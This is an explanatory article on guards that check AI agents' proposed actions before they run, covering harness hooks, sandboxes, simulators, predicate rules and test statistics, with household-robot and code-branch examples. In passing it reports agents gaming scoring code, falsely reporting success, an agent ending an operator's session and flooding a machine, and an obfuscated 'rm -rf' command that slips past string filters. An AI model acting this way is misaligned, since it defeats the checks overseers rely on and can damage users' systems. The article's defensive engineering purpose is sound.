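# Checking the actions of language-model agents before they run: code tests, human approval and safety memory

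## What is checked between an agent's proposal and its action?

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text or, in some robots, numbers that represent movements. A program called the *harness* reads that output and runs the shell command, edits the file, calls the web service or moves the robot arm. Because the model and the harness are separate, another program can inspect a proposed action before the harness carries it out.

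A *proposed action* is a command, tool call, program or robot motion that an agent has output but that has not yet been carried out. A *guard* is software, separate from the agent, that allows, blocks, changes or escalates a proposed action. Escalating means handing the decision to a person or a further check.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The harness gives the model an observation, which consists of the user's instruction and the result of the last action, such as the output of a command or a camera image. The model proposes an action, the harness executes it, and the result goes into the next observation. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of proposing an action. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works this way. Its harness takes the user's input and uses the model to generate either tool calls or responses, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article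 Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

*RoboSafe* (2025), which describes a guard for household robots, writes the same loop in symbols. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *T*), where *T* is its instruction. The environment executes *a*ₜ and returns *o*ₜ₊₁. The policy π is a probability distribution from which the model samples, so the same instruction in the same kitchen can produce a safe action on one run and a dangerous one on the next. This is a good reason to check each action before it runs, even if the agent did well in testing.

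The guard acts after the model has output *a*ₜ and before the environment executes it. In RoboSafe, the guard uses only *T*, *o*ₜ and *a*ₜ and treats the agent as a black box. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users add their own check at the same point through an event named PreToolUse. According to Anthropic's documentation, this event fires before a tool call executes and can block it. In an example from Anthropic, a user installs a short script that denies any command containing "rm -rf", the Unix command for deleting a directory and everything in it. When the agent proposes "rm -rf /tmp/build", the script returns "deny", the harness does not run the command, and the agent carries on with its task.

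A guard can do more than allow or block an action. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) defines four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. An action that gets a warning still runs, while one marked for review goes to a person or a secondary policy. If the guard crashes, it returns "review", so that the failure does not let every action run unchecked. RoboSafe can also trigger a replan, which inserts a corrective step before the agent continues.

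An agent may try again after an action is refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that returns each denial to the agent with the reason and a suggestion to find a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the human.

### Tool calls, programs and motions

The form of a proposed action strongly affects how much a guard can work out about it. The easiest case is a *typed tool call*, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as read_file with the path "/data/r.txt". Yang's guard receives each action as a record with a category (such as file deletion or network request), the tool's name, a description, the parameters, the raw content, a session identifier and a time. A guard can compare a path or web address in such a record with a list of permitted ones.

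A generated program is harder to check. The guard can read all of it, but its effects depend on variables, files and other programs that come into play only when it runs. Yang gives the example "r=rm; $r -rf /", which tries to delete the entire file system without containing the string "rm -rf". Anthropic instructs its guard to judge real effects over surface wording. The guard examines any script that the agent writes and then runs, and it treats a chain of commands as one action.

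A guard can also be placed lower down, where the program meets the operating system. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare guards at different positions. A guard inside the harness can inspect the tool's name, its arguments and the session's context. A guard in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can detect which file a process opened or which address it contacted, but not which tool call or session caused it. The position also determines *coverage*, the share of an agent's actions that pass through the check.

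Some robots use a language model as a planner that picks skills from a library, so "turn on the microwave" is much like a tool call. Others use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, usually a short chunk at a time. These chunks contain no named action for a guard to look up. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a guard for this case. It takes in the instruction, the camera image, the robot's body state and the proposed chunk, and outputs a confidence that the chunk is sound. If the score is low, the robot's model samples another chunk. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds. Guards that consult a large external model are far slower, at roughly one check per second according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), which limits their use against fast collisions.

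In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need separate checks on plans and motor commands. A filter on motor commands can keep an arm from striking someone, but it cannot infer when handing over a knife is dangerous. A model that reasons about knives and recipients could make that judgment, but it reacts too slowly to prevent a collision.

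### The microwave and the branches

RoboSafe's leading example is a household robot that proposes to turn on a microwave. This is safe if the microwave contains only food, but a fire hazard if there is a metal fork inside. The command is the same in both cases, so a guard cannot tell them apart by inspecting the command alone. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of hazards for household robots, rates a microwave running with metal inside as severe and lists the object's material and location as the two facts on which the hazard depends. A guard therefore needs to know the state of the world, including what is inside the closed microwave.

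A record of earlier actions can supply some of that information. If the robot put a fork in the microwave three steps ago, the record reveals the danger even when the camera does not. RoboSafe includes rules that use this history, such as requiring the robot to have taken the fork out before it switches the microwave on. Some hazards develop only over time. Turning on a stove is an ordinary part of cooking, but it becomes dangerous if the robot never turns the stove off.

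More capable robots do not necessarily avoid these situations. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of scenes that require the same movement, which is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. For example, a robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop, or inserts a plug-like object into a harmless slot or an electrical socket. The researchers further trained four vision-language-action models on safe demonstrations only. The models got better at the safe tasks but also completed more of the hazardous ones, though no hazardous instruction had appeared in that training. The experiment also recorded how close a robot came to an irreversible step, because a robot that drops the power bank on its way to the stove has failed through clumsiness rather than caution.

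The other example comes from software. Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called *branches*. A local branch is on one person's machine, and a remote branch is on a server that colleagues share. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

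The problem here is the agent's lack of authority, not the state of the world. The branches may well have been old, and the command would have worked as intended. But the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The same command would have been fine if the user had written "delete the remote branches we merged last year". A guard needs the user's own words to tell these cases apart. A guard in the kernel does not have them, because it would detect little more than a connection to the code server.

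*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that some requests leave out information needed to resolve their ambiguities, and that no model, however capable, can supply it. That seems right, but it does not follow that a guard must know what the user meant in order to act sensibly. By default, Anthropic's guard treats everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This will block some deletions that the user would have welcomed, but the user can then authorise them.

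Whether a coding agent's action is safe can also depend on its earlier actions. Yang describes a sequence in which an agent reads a file of passwords, re-encodes its contents and posts the result to a web address. Each step is ordinary by itself, but together they amount to stealing the passwords.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might propose an action that should be blocked: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model that pursues its own goals. Blocking the action is the remedy in each case, but the cause matters for testing because an attacker, unlike an agent making an honest mistake, looks for cases the guard gets wrong.

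### Misses and false alarms

A guard's *miss rate*, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Its *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. In an invented example, three guards each check the same 1,000 actions proposed by an agent, 20 of them dangerous and 980 harmless.

| Guard | Dangerous: blocked | Dangerous: allowed | Harmless: blocked | Harmless: allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
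|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guard | 18 | 2 | 49 | 931 | 10% | 5% |
| Blocks everything | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Allows everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 100% | 0% |

The guard that blocks everything misses no dangerous actions, but nobody would use it because the agent could do nothing. A miss rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. Overall accuracy is also misleading when dangerous actions are rare. The guard that allows everything misses all 20 dangerous actions but still judges 980 of 1,000 correctly, or 98%, while the ordinary guard judges 949 correctly.

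Because harmful actions are rare, 49 of the 67 actions that the ordinary guard blocks are harmless. If the guard sent every blocked action to a person for approval, nearly three in four requests would be pointless. Many such requests can cause *approval fatigue*, a decline in the person's attention.

Retries raise the chance that a dangerous action gets past a check. If an agent tries three variants of the action, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is only a rough guide because real variants are rarely independent, but the miss rate per action understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

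The harm a false alarm does depends on the agent. When a check wrongly blocks Anthropic's coding agent, the agent usually has to retry once. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan, so stopping a moving robot can be the wrong action. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore says evaluators should report the gain in safety together with task success, delay, how often interventions occur and how often the robot recovers.

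Both rates depend on who decided what counts as dangerous. Sun and colleagues report that their guard passes 2% of "invalid" motion chunks on a simulated test set. Their labels come from a learned estimate of how much a chunk helps the task, with a penalty for chunks that precede a failure such as a collision or a dropped object. This is a reasonable way to label bad motions, but a dangerous task done skillfully, such as putting a fork in a microwave, could still count as valid.

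### Proofs, bounds and measured rates

Claims about guards come in three strengths, and it is easy to read one as another.

A *proof under stated assumptions* covers every case that satisfies the assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read files only inside a project's directory. One can prove that a guard never allows a read elsewhere, assuming that every read goes through the guard and that the guard correctly identifies the file each path leads to. Filters that keep a robot arm away from obstacles can also carry proofs, but Kim and colleagues point out that these filters rely on a predefined set of unsafe states and a sufficiently accurate model of how the robot moves. If the set omits metal in the microwave, the filter may allow the robot to put it there even though the proof is valid.

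A *statistical bound* is an upper limit on a guard's miss rate, given at a stated level of confidence. If the true miss rate is *m*, the guard catches all of *n* independent dangerous test actions with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *m* of approximately 3/*n*. So if a guard catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions without a miss. The bound assumes that future dangerous actions come from the same source as the tested ones. That assumption fails if an attacker picks the actions, and it may fail if the agent switches to a new model.

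A *measured rate on a test set* is the weakest claim and by far the most common. Anthropic reports that its guard let through 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Even for a random sample of that size, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from roughly 9% to 30%. This sample was not random, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, and so leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Larger test sets tend to have other weaknesses. Yang's guard gave the expected verdict on 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but only after Yang had patched its rules, so Yang does not present the figure as a result on unseen cases.

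### Three families of safeguard

Safeguards between proposal and action fall into three families, which many systems combine. The first uses code to run the proposed program in a *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), try the action in a *simulator*, or express safety rules as *predicates*, small tests that return true or false, such as "metal is in the microwave". The second uses an *approval prompt* to ask a person to allow or refuse an action or a whole plan. The third uses a *safety memory*, a store of past cases, rules or predicates that the guard retrieves when it judges something new. In the branch example, a safeguard could run the deletion on a copy of the repository, ask the user "local or remote?", or look up what happened the last time somebody asked for a clean-up.

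## What does running the code in a sandbox or simulator show?

In the branch example, a guard could copy the repository, run the agent's deletion on the copy and list the branches that disappeared. This would expose a pattern that matches too many branches, but it would not show whether the user wanted those branches gone. A trial run gives evidence only about the effects that the copy reproduces and that a person or program checks afterwards.

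A sandbox runs the actual program but cuts off or replaces its surroundings, for example by blocking network access and giving the program copies of files. A simulator also replaces the physical world by calculating how a robot's joints and the objects they touch would move.

### The parts of a testing module

For *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) built a module that tests C++ programs for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the vehicle in front. An engineer supplies a specification and a language model writes the program. The module extracts the code from the model's reply, installs the libraries it needs and runs a series of checks on it, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

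The first check confirms that the main function has the expected name and place. The module then compiles the program and runs a static analyser, a tool that looks for memory leaks and breaches of coding rules without executing the code. Next, unit tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the specified ones. A program that passes these checks then controls a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator.

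During the drive, a separate monitoring program records the car's true position and speed, and those of other vehicles, from the simulator. When the time is up, it calculates whether the car kept its distance and whether its acceleration and braking stayed below 5 m/s². If a check fails, the module returns an error to the model, which writes a new version of the code, and the checks start again.

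Kirchner and Knoll generated the function three times. The model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass every check before the simulator, and about half of those were attempts at the unit tests. All three programs then followed the lead car at roughly 10 metres in simulation, but none of them drove a real car.

The module withholds the details of failed unit tests from the model, because a model shown those details can write code that passes those tests but few others. For the same reason, the lead car's behavior varies between simulated drives.

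A robot program usually calls many routines, so the record of a run, or *trace*, has to be more detailed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which language models write programs for robots, laboratories and factories. One of these, ASPIRE, records every call to the robot's perception, planning and control routines, with the arguments, the result, and camera images from before and after. In one case, a robot's planner failed because its target was within about 20 cm of a table edge and triggered collision avoidance. The trace showed which call had failed, and the agent replaced it with a routine that tries several angles of approach.

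The form of the report that goes back to the agent also matters. Li and colleagues describe a controlled study on five simulated tasks. Reports organised by the robot's skills led to 52% success on new test cases, compared with 25% for a single report per run. But it isn't always clear that the agent uses the diagnosis. In another experiment, a small model repaired 85% of its failed programs after receiving advice that matched the failure, 86% after advice meant for a different failure, and 68% when it simply tried again.

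One simulated run of a robot program takes seconds to minutes. That delay is acceptable for a program that a factory will run all week, but hard to justify before every shell command.

### Limiting what the program can do

A module that runs untrusted code has to restrict it during the run. STELP (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) is a system that executes Python programs under such restrictions. It parses a program into a tree of statements and expressions and compares the tree with a list of permitted elements. The configuration used in the paper's safety test permits ordinary loops and functions, a few built-in functions and eight standard libraries. It refuses `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, and stops any program that takes longer than 200 milliseconds or goes through a loop more than 100,000 times.

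An *allow-list* permits only the functions on it and blocks all others, however the program writes the call. A rule that denies "rm -rf", by contrast, fails when a program assembles the same command from pieces.

To test STELP, Shinde and colleagues had a language model insert faults and attacks into 164 harmless programs. After people removed the bad samples, 470 unsafe programs remained. STELP blocked all 470 and ran 98.1% of the harmless programs. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that searches code for known insecure patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

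The comparison favors STELP because Shinde and colleagues configured it to grant only the permissions that those same harmless programs needed. The programs are short exercises that have no reason to open a file or contact a server. An agent that does real work needs wider permissions, and each added permission lets an unsafe program do more. The perfect block rate is therefore weak evidence of how well STELP would work with a coding agent.

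STELP also executes a program statement by statement while enforcing the rules. In one example, a program searches Wikipedia, adds a record to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the program at the last step, after the earlier steps have run. A guard that works this way needs either a disposable copy of the database or a way to undo the write.

When STELP blocks a program, a second language model turns the error into advice for the model that wrote it. About 90% of the samples became acceptable in fewer than two retries. "Acceptable" here means that the new version fits the configuration, so retrying won't remove harmful behavior that the configuration permits.

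### A box that would not let go

Some failures can't be seen by reading a program's code. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to RobotStudio, ABB's simulator for industrial robots. The model wrote a program for an arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor with a suction cup and places them on a pallet.

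The program's release height left 40 mm of clearance above a box 100 mm tall. It used the same height for boxes 200 mm tall, which put the tip of the tool inside the box, 60 mm below the top. The program compiled and the arm could reach all its targets, but the suction cup failed to release the taller box.

The testing software detected this error without anyone looking at a picture. After the command to switch off the suction, it checked the suction signal and the box's position. It accepted a placement only if the box had stopped moving with the tool and stayed near its intended place on the pallet. The corrected program raised the release height by 100 mm, the difference between the two boxes. A structural check could not have found the error because the code was valid. A review of the program's meaning caught only part of the error because the review did not model the suction cup's geometry.

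In a second task, the arm had to build a pyramid from 14 of the taller boxes. The first two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach. The third placed six boxes correctly before a wrist joint went out of range because of how the joints moved over repeated cycles. A test of only the first five boxes would have missed this fault.

People prepared the simulated cell, its tools and its signals beforehand, and they confirmed the final results. Zhou and colleagues ran everything in one simulated cell, so their work shows that a simulator can expose such errors, but not how often it does or whether the corrected programs work on a real arm.

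### Screening positions before the program exists

A simulator can also check the inputs to a program before the model writes it. In *ModuLoop*, Yoon, Lee and Sim (2025) wanted a model to write code that calibrates a camera to a robot arm by working out where the camera is relative to the arm. The arm has to move to several positions while the camera takes images, and a bad position could make the arm hit itself or something else.

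The language model proposes a set of positions for the tip of the arm. An inverse kinematics calculation keeps only the positions that at least one set of joint angles would reach. The simulator then tries to move the arm to each remaining position and labels it reachable, colliding or unreachable. The next request to the model includes these labels, and the cycle continues until there are enough reachable positions.

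Yoon and colleagues report that 100% of the positions from this procedure were reachable, compared with 57% of those calculated from the arm's geometry alone. Adding an inverse-kinematics check on the real robot raised the 57% to 83%.

The screening covers only the positions, not the program that later moves the arm between them. Yoon and colleagues debug that program on the real robot. In 30 trials, the full system produced code without syntax errors in 29 and a calibration within the required 2 cm in 26. For tasks in which the arm picks up objects, they considered the risk of collisions too high for repeated trials, so they had the language model go through a checklist of possible failures instead. The model therefore received no feedback from running the code on these tasks, where a mistake could do the most damage.

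### From code that parses to code that works

"The program passed" can mean several quite different things. Li and colleagues collect results that show how many programs meet one standard but fail the next.

| What the program achieved | What it may still fail to do | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Its syntax is correct | Describe a solvable problem | ViLaIn, which writes planning problems: at least 99% had correct syntax, but in the hardest domain only 58% led to a valid plan |
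| It builds | Behave correctly when it runs | ROSTrans, which tests the conversion of old robot code: about 74% of programs built and 17% passed the tests |
| It runs without errors | Reach the goal | GenSim2, which writes simulated robot tasks: 94% ran and 78% could be solved |
| It reaches the goal in simulation | Reach it on a real robot | ReSkill, which rebuilds real tasks in simulation: 72 of 80 trials succeeded in simulation and 62 of 80 on the robot |
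| It reaches the goal | Do so safely | SafeVLA-Bench, which tests learned robot policies: 38–56% of successful runs in one simulator broke at least one safety rule |

These figures come from different systems and tasks, so multiplying them would be meaningless, but they show that no level in the table can substitute for the one below it.

Running programs can reveal differences between them that scoring their structure mostly misses. SemaPLC writes programs for the computers that run factory equipment. When its developers scored programs by structure alone, all the methods they compared came within 10 points of one another. When they ran the programs on a live controller and compared the traces with those of a correct program, SemaPLC averaged 52 and the other methods averaged between 22 and 31.

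A program can pass a simulator without doing the requested task. An early system for a liquid-handling robot returned errors from the manufacturer's simulator to GPT-4 until the script ran without errors. For one long protocol, the final script bypassed the errors and did not carry out the operations the user had requested.

For a guard, the bottom row of the table matters most. A household robot can put a pot on the right burner and knock something over on the way. A test that checks only whether the pot reached the burner will pass that run, so the guard has to check for harm separately, by applying safety rules to the trace or to the proposed action.

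### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator reproduces only what its makers modelled. If a household simulator represents the shapes and joints of a kitchen but not what microwaves do to metal, a robot can switch on the microwave with a fork inside and nothing will happen in the simulation, so the test will never reveal the danger.

The drop in success from simulation to reality also varies too much for a guard to apply a standard discount. In Agentic RSR, a system in which coding agents develop programs in reconstructed scenes, the programs solved 10 tasks in simulation and 8 of those on the real robot. In a robotic endoscopy project, recorded data appeared to support one combination of controllers, but it failed all 16 physical insertion attempts, each of which ended in an emergency stop. After people labelled the outcomes of physical trials and a coding agent revised the controller over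 four generations, it succeeded in 17 of 21 attempts.

One remedy is to test the simulator too. In SimEX, a coding agent first builds its tools in simulation, then uses a few physical trials to correct the simulator. The corrected simulator screens later repairs. SimEX learned tasks such as folding a towel with about ten minutes of real robot time. This works when a failed trial does little harm, but not for hazards such as microwave fires, because correcting the simulator would mean starting fires in the user's kitchen.

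Some systems skip the simulator and have a language model predict what the program would do. This takes little compute, and one such system reportedly performs about as well as methods that execute the code. But if the same kind of model writes the program and predicts its outcome, the program and the prediction may rest on the same false assumption about the world. Li and colleagues therefore argue that developers need to establish how well such predictions match actual runs.

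### Who writes the test of success?

Suppose a model interprets "put the pot on the stove" to mean that the pot must be directly above the burner. It writes a program that moves the pot there and a test that checks only the pot's horizontal position. The test passes even if the gripper is still holding the pot in the air, because the program and the test share the same misreading of the user's instruction.

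Such errors occur in practice. Tests that language models wrote for factory control code ran most of the statements in the simpler programs, but often contained wrong assertions about what the code should do. In a study of a machine that dismantles electric-car batteries, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task in one mode were false reports of success, in which the agent's inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

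Tests written by people also contain errors. An audit of seven robot benchmarks found 22 bugs and four design limitations. One test counted a bottle as placed in a bin when the robot had knocked it off the table.

An agent that can read the test has a further advantage, which one experiment measured on 16 tasks whose scoring code disagreed with their instructions. Skills learned with access to the scoring code succeeded in 51.6% of runs, compared with 27.8% for skills learned from success or failure alone. When the researchers rewrote the scoring code to follow the instructions and rescored the same runs, the rates were 45.0% and 47.2%, respectively. Reading the code had helped the agent pass the original test but had not helped it do what the instructions asked.

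One safeguard is to separate writing the program from writing its test. PyRUA-DataFarm, which generates training data for robots, has one agent role write the success test and freezes that test before another role writes the program. The program must then pass from starting positions that its author has not used, and an independent reviewer examines every recorded run. This prevents the program's author from adjusting the test to fit, but the roles could still share a misreading of the task, particularly if the same model fills all of them.

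### Judges that mistake failure for success

Where no simple test exists, many systems ask a vision-language model to judge from images whether the robot succeeded. These judgments can be wrong. In an early example from *LLM2Swarm*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) uploaded a video of simulated robots wandering at random and asked ChatGPT-4o whether the robots were flocking successfully, and it concluded that they were.

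RoboTwin 2.0, which generates robot programs and refines them in simulation, uses a visual judge that was tested more systematically. It scored an F1 of 0.302 on 130 labelled runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are correct and the share of real successes it recognises, so a perfect judge scores 1. Li and colleagues read the results as showing that the judge called 61 of 101 failed runs successes. Together with its overall accuracy of 43.1%, this implies that only 16 of its 77 "success" verdicts were correct. A judge that always answered "failure" would have been right in 78% of cases, but it would never have identified a working program.

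That judge is unusually poor. On FailBench, a set of attempts at handling objects, the best of 13 visual judges reached a *balanced accuracy* of 0.77. This measure averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so random guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, no judge exceeded 0.60. Contact failures can be nearly impossible to see, which limits how much a better model could improve with the same camera. By contrast, the judge in a system called Thea was correct at 93% of 90 checkpoints.

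All of Thea's errors were false successes, and most of the other studies that report the kind of error also found mainly false successes. These are the worse error for a guard, because a false success lets a faulty program through, while a false failure leads to another attempt.

A benchmark called SEAR recorded what can happen when nobody catches such errors. An agent built its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 runs. The detector marked 699 later runs as successful and was wrong about 91% of them. Each success verdict ended the attempt and was stored in the agent's memory as fact. The agent's final score was 4.6%, while two other runs of the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

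A judge's error rate can also change as programs improve. In one simulated study, researchers tuned a controller until its success rate rose from 67% to 97%. In some of the remaining failures, the object hovered instead of coming to rest in a tray. The judge accepted 31% of such failures before the tuning and 50% afterwards, because more of them now occurred below the tray's rim, where it rarely detected them. Fewer bad runs got past the judge in total, but anyone relying on the earlier error rate would have overestimated how well it caught these failures. A judge therefore needs to be retested on the failures that the current system produces.

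### What 300 clean runs establish

The statistical bound on a guard's miss rate also applies to a program's failure rate. After 300 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the program fails less than about 1% of the time.

After only ten clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after only three, as high as 63%. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a robot that repeats a task 1,000 times a day would fail about ten times a day.

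The runs must be independent. A deterministic simulator with the same starting conditions produces the same run every time, so 300 repetitions count as one. The tester has to vary the things that vary in use, such as the positions of objects, the lighting and the friction. The bound then holds only for conditions drawn that way. For example, 300 clean runs with 100 mm boxes would not have revealed the problem with the 200 mm box.

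The program must also stay fixed while the runs accumulate. If an agent revises its program until one version passes, the tests have helped select that version, so its clean record overstates its reliability. In one simulation study, picking the best of 27 noisy evaluations, each of 100 runs, overstated the winner's success rate by 9.8 percentage points. To avoid this, testers can set aside fresh test conditions, run the final version on them once and use only those runs for the bound.

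Finally, the calculation assumes that the verdicts are correct. If the judge detects only 40% of failures, as RoboTwin 2.0's did, then 300 "success" verdicts limit the rate of detected failures to 1%, but the true failure rate could be as high as 2.5%. This correction also assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, more runs won't reveal it.

### Isolation is an assumption too

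Whether a trial run can harm anything outside the test depends on how the environment is configured, though the discussion so far has assumed that it can't. RHO is a system in which coding agents edit robot programs. In a preliminary run with a simulated robot, an agent ended the operator's remote session and then overloaded the computer running the simulation by flooding it with processes.

A sandbox is isolated only if its network routes are closed, its passwords don't work elsewhere and its servers are stand-ins for the real ones. A clean test result doesn't confirm any of this, because a program that never tries to leave the sandbox produces the same result whether or not the sandbox is isolated. The operator has to test the isolation separately, for instance with a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address and should fail. Shinde and colleagues point out that controlling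 network access makes sandboxes more complex to run, and they recommend several layers of protection. If one layer is misconfigured, another may still contain the program.

Robots need limits on speed, force and workspace as well as software isolation, because a program can stay within its permitted files and processes and still command an arm to swing into someone. These limits have to apply where commands reach the motors and hold even if an agent keeps retrying.

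The program that eventually runs may also differ from the one that was tested. A system for trapped-ion experiments prevents this with an authorisation token. The system issues the token only after a hardware simulator has run the script and checked it against each device's limits, or an operator has approved it. The token is tied to the exact contents of the request, so if the agent changes anything afterwards, the hardware rejects the call.

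## How can a guard turn safety rules into code that tests each action?

A guard can also test an action against a safety rule without simulating its effects. Before a robot switches on a microwave, the guard checks whether a predicate such as "metal is in the microwave" is true, and blocks the action if it is. A computer can do this almost instantly, and the same inputs always give the same result. Writing the right predicate and supplying it with correct facts is harder, and many guards use a language model for both.

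### From a written policy to guard code

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *GuardAgent*, an early guard of this kind, and presented it as the first agent designed to safeguard other agents. A developer gives GuardAgent a safety policy in ordinary language and a description of the agent it will guard. For each request, GuardAgent also receives the user's input and a log of what the agent proposes to do.

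In the main example, a hospital agent answers questions by querying patient databases, and the policy lets physicians, nurses and administrators read different ones. Suppose an administrator requests a patient's lab results. GuardAgent's language model first writes a plan: find the policy's access rules for the user's role, list the databases the query needs, and compare the two. The model then turns the plan into a short Python program, which GuardAgent runs. Administrators may not read the lab database, so GuardAgent denies the request and names the database as the reason. The prompts for planning and coding both include similar past cases as examples.

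The program is supposed to call only functions from a fixed *toolbox*. Xiang and colleagues set this limit because the model otherwise tends to invent functions, and a program that calls an invented function crashes without reaching a verdict. The toolbox started with two functions, one for access rights and one for rules about users, and developers can add more. When the researchers removed the relevant functions and the stored code examples, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran at the first attempt fell from 100% to 90.8%, and the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 98.7% to 90.8%.

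GuardAgent's original results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Xiang and colleagues tested it on 316 hospital requests and 200 web tasks. The web tasks had six rules, such as "a user without a driver's license cannot rent a car". With GPT-4, GuardAgent's verdicts were 98.7% accurate on the hospital requests and 90.0% accurate on the web tasks. GPT-4 scored 97.5% and 82.5% when it judged the same cases without writing code.

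Code made a larger difference to whether the guard gave the right reasons for denying a request. GuardAgent denied the request and identified every forbidden database in 97.5% of the hospital cases where access should have been denied, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4 without code. In one failure without code, the model added the diagnosis database to a nurse's list of permitted databases and then granted access to it.

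On the web tasks, GuardAgent with GPT-4 raised no false alarms but missed 20 of the 100 forbidden actions. It did worst on a rule about films, music and videos, because the model did not recognise that the rule covered some detailed requests, so its code did not enforce the rule on them.

### Predicates about the current scene

GuardAgent's rules concern facts already on record, such as a user's role or age. A household robot usually has no record of what is in the kitchen, so *RoboSafe* uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to describe the scene and write predicates for each proposed action.

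The model lists the name, state and properties, such as sharpness, of each visible object. The guard adds the robot's state, including what it is holding, and retrieves similar cases from a long-term memory. Each case contains an observation, an action, the instruction, the recent actions, a written explanation of the risk, and predicates in code. The memory starts with eight cases that a language model generated from examples in a benchmark of household tasks.

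To choose which cases to retrieve, the guard gives each stored case *m* a score:

*S*(*m*) = ω(*y*) · [λ · cos(*q*ₐ, *k*ₐ) + (1 − λ) · cos(*q*꜀, *k*꜀)]

A text encoder turns the new situation (*q*) and the stored case (*k*) into lists of numbers, and the cosine measures how similar the lists are. The subscript *a* stands for the action alone and *c* for its context, meaning the observation, the instruction and the recent actions. RoboSafe sets λ to 0.6, which gives the action slightly more weight than the context, and retrieves the three highest-scoring cases.

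The weight ω(*y*) is inversely proportional to how common the case's label, "benign" or "risky", is in the memory. It stops the many benign cases from crowding out the risky ones. Suppose the memory holds six benign cases and two risky ones. A risky case then counts three times as much as a benign one, so a risky case with a similarity of 0.6 would outrank a benign one with 0.9. If the memory grew to 95 benign and five risky cases, the ratio would be 19 to 1, and the guard would retrieve risky cases almost regardless of relevance. This could increase false alarms, but RoboSafe's ablation tests don't show whether it does, because they vary λ and the guard's model but not this weight.

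Guided by the retrieved cases, the model explains whether the new action is dangerous and writes a set of predicates, φ₁ to φₙ. The guard runs them in Python and combines the results:

*L*(*a*ₜ) = φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ∨ … ∨ φₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the guard blocks the action if any predicate returns true. Adding a predicate can catch another hazard or cause another false alarm, but it can never unblock an action that another predicate blocks.

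### Predicates about the order of actions

At the start of a task, RoboSafe's model also reads the instruction and infers *temporal predicates*, which test the sequence of actions. Each one links a trigger action to a response action that keeps the trigger safe.

| Type | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | The response must come before the trigger | Take the fork out of the microwave before turning it on |
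| Obligation | The response must follow the trigger within a set number of steps | Turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on |
| Adjacency | The response must come immediately after the trigger | Put a hot pan down straight after lifting it (an invented example) |

If the robot's recent actions violate one of these predicates, the guard triggers a replan to add the missing response. This is usually better for the user than blocking the action, because the robot can still finish the task. But the model infers these predicates from the instruction alone, so an instruction like "Heat the soup" is unlikely to produce a predicate about forks.

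### The microwave, step by step

Suppose a robot has put a bowl of soup and a fork in the microwave, closed the door and proposed "turn on microwave". RoboSafe checks the order of actions first. If the model inferred at the start that the fork must come out, the guard finds no such step in the record and inserts it. If the model inferred no such rule, the outcome depends on the predicates about the scene. An invented one might look like this:

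```python
def risky(action, scene):
    return action == "turn on microwave" and any(
        item["material"] == "metal"
        for item in scene["microwave_contents"]
    )
```

If the list of contents includes the fork, the function returns true and the guard blocks the action. If it includes only the soup, the function returns false and the robot heats the soup.

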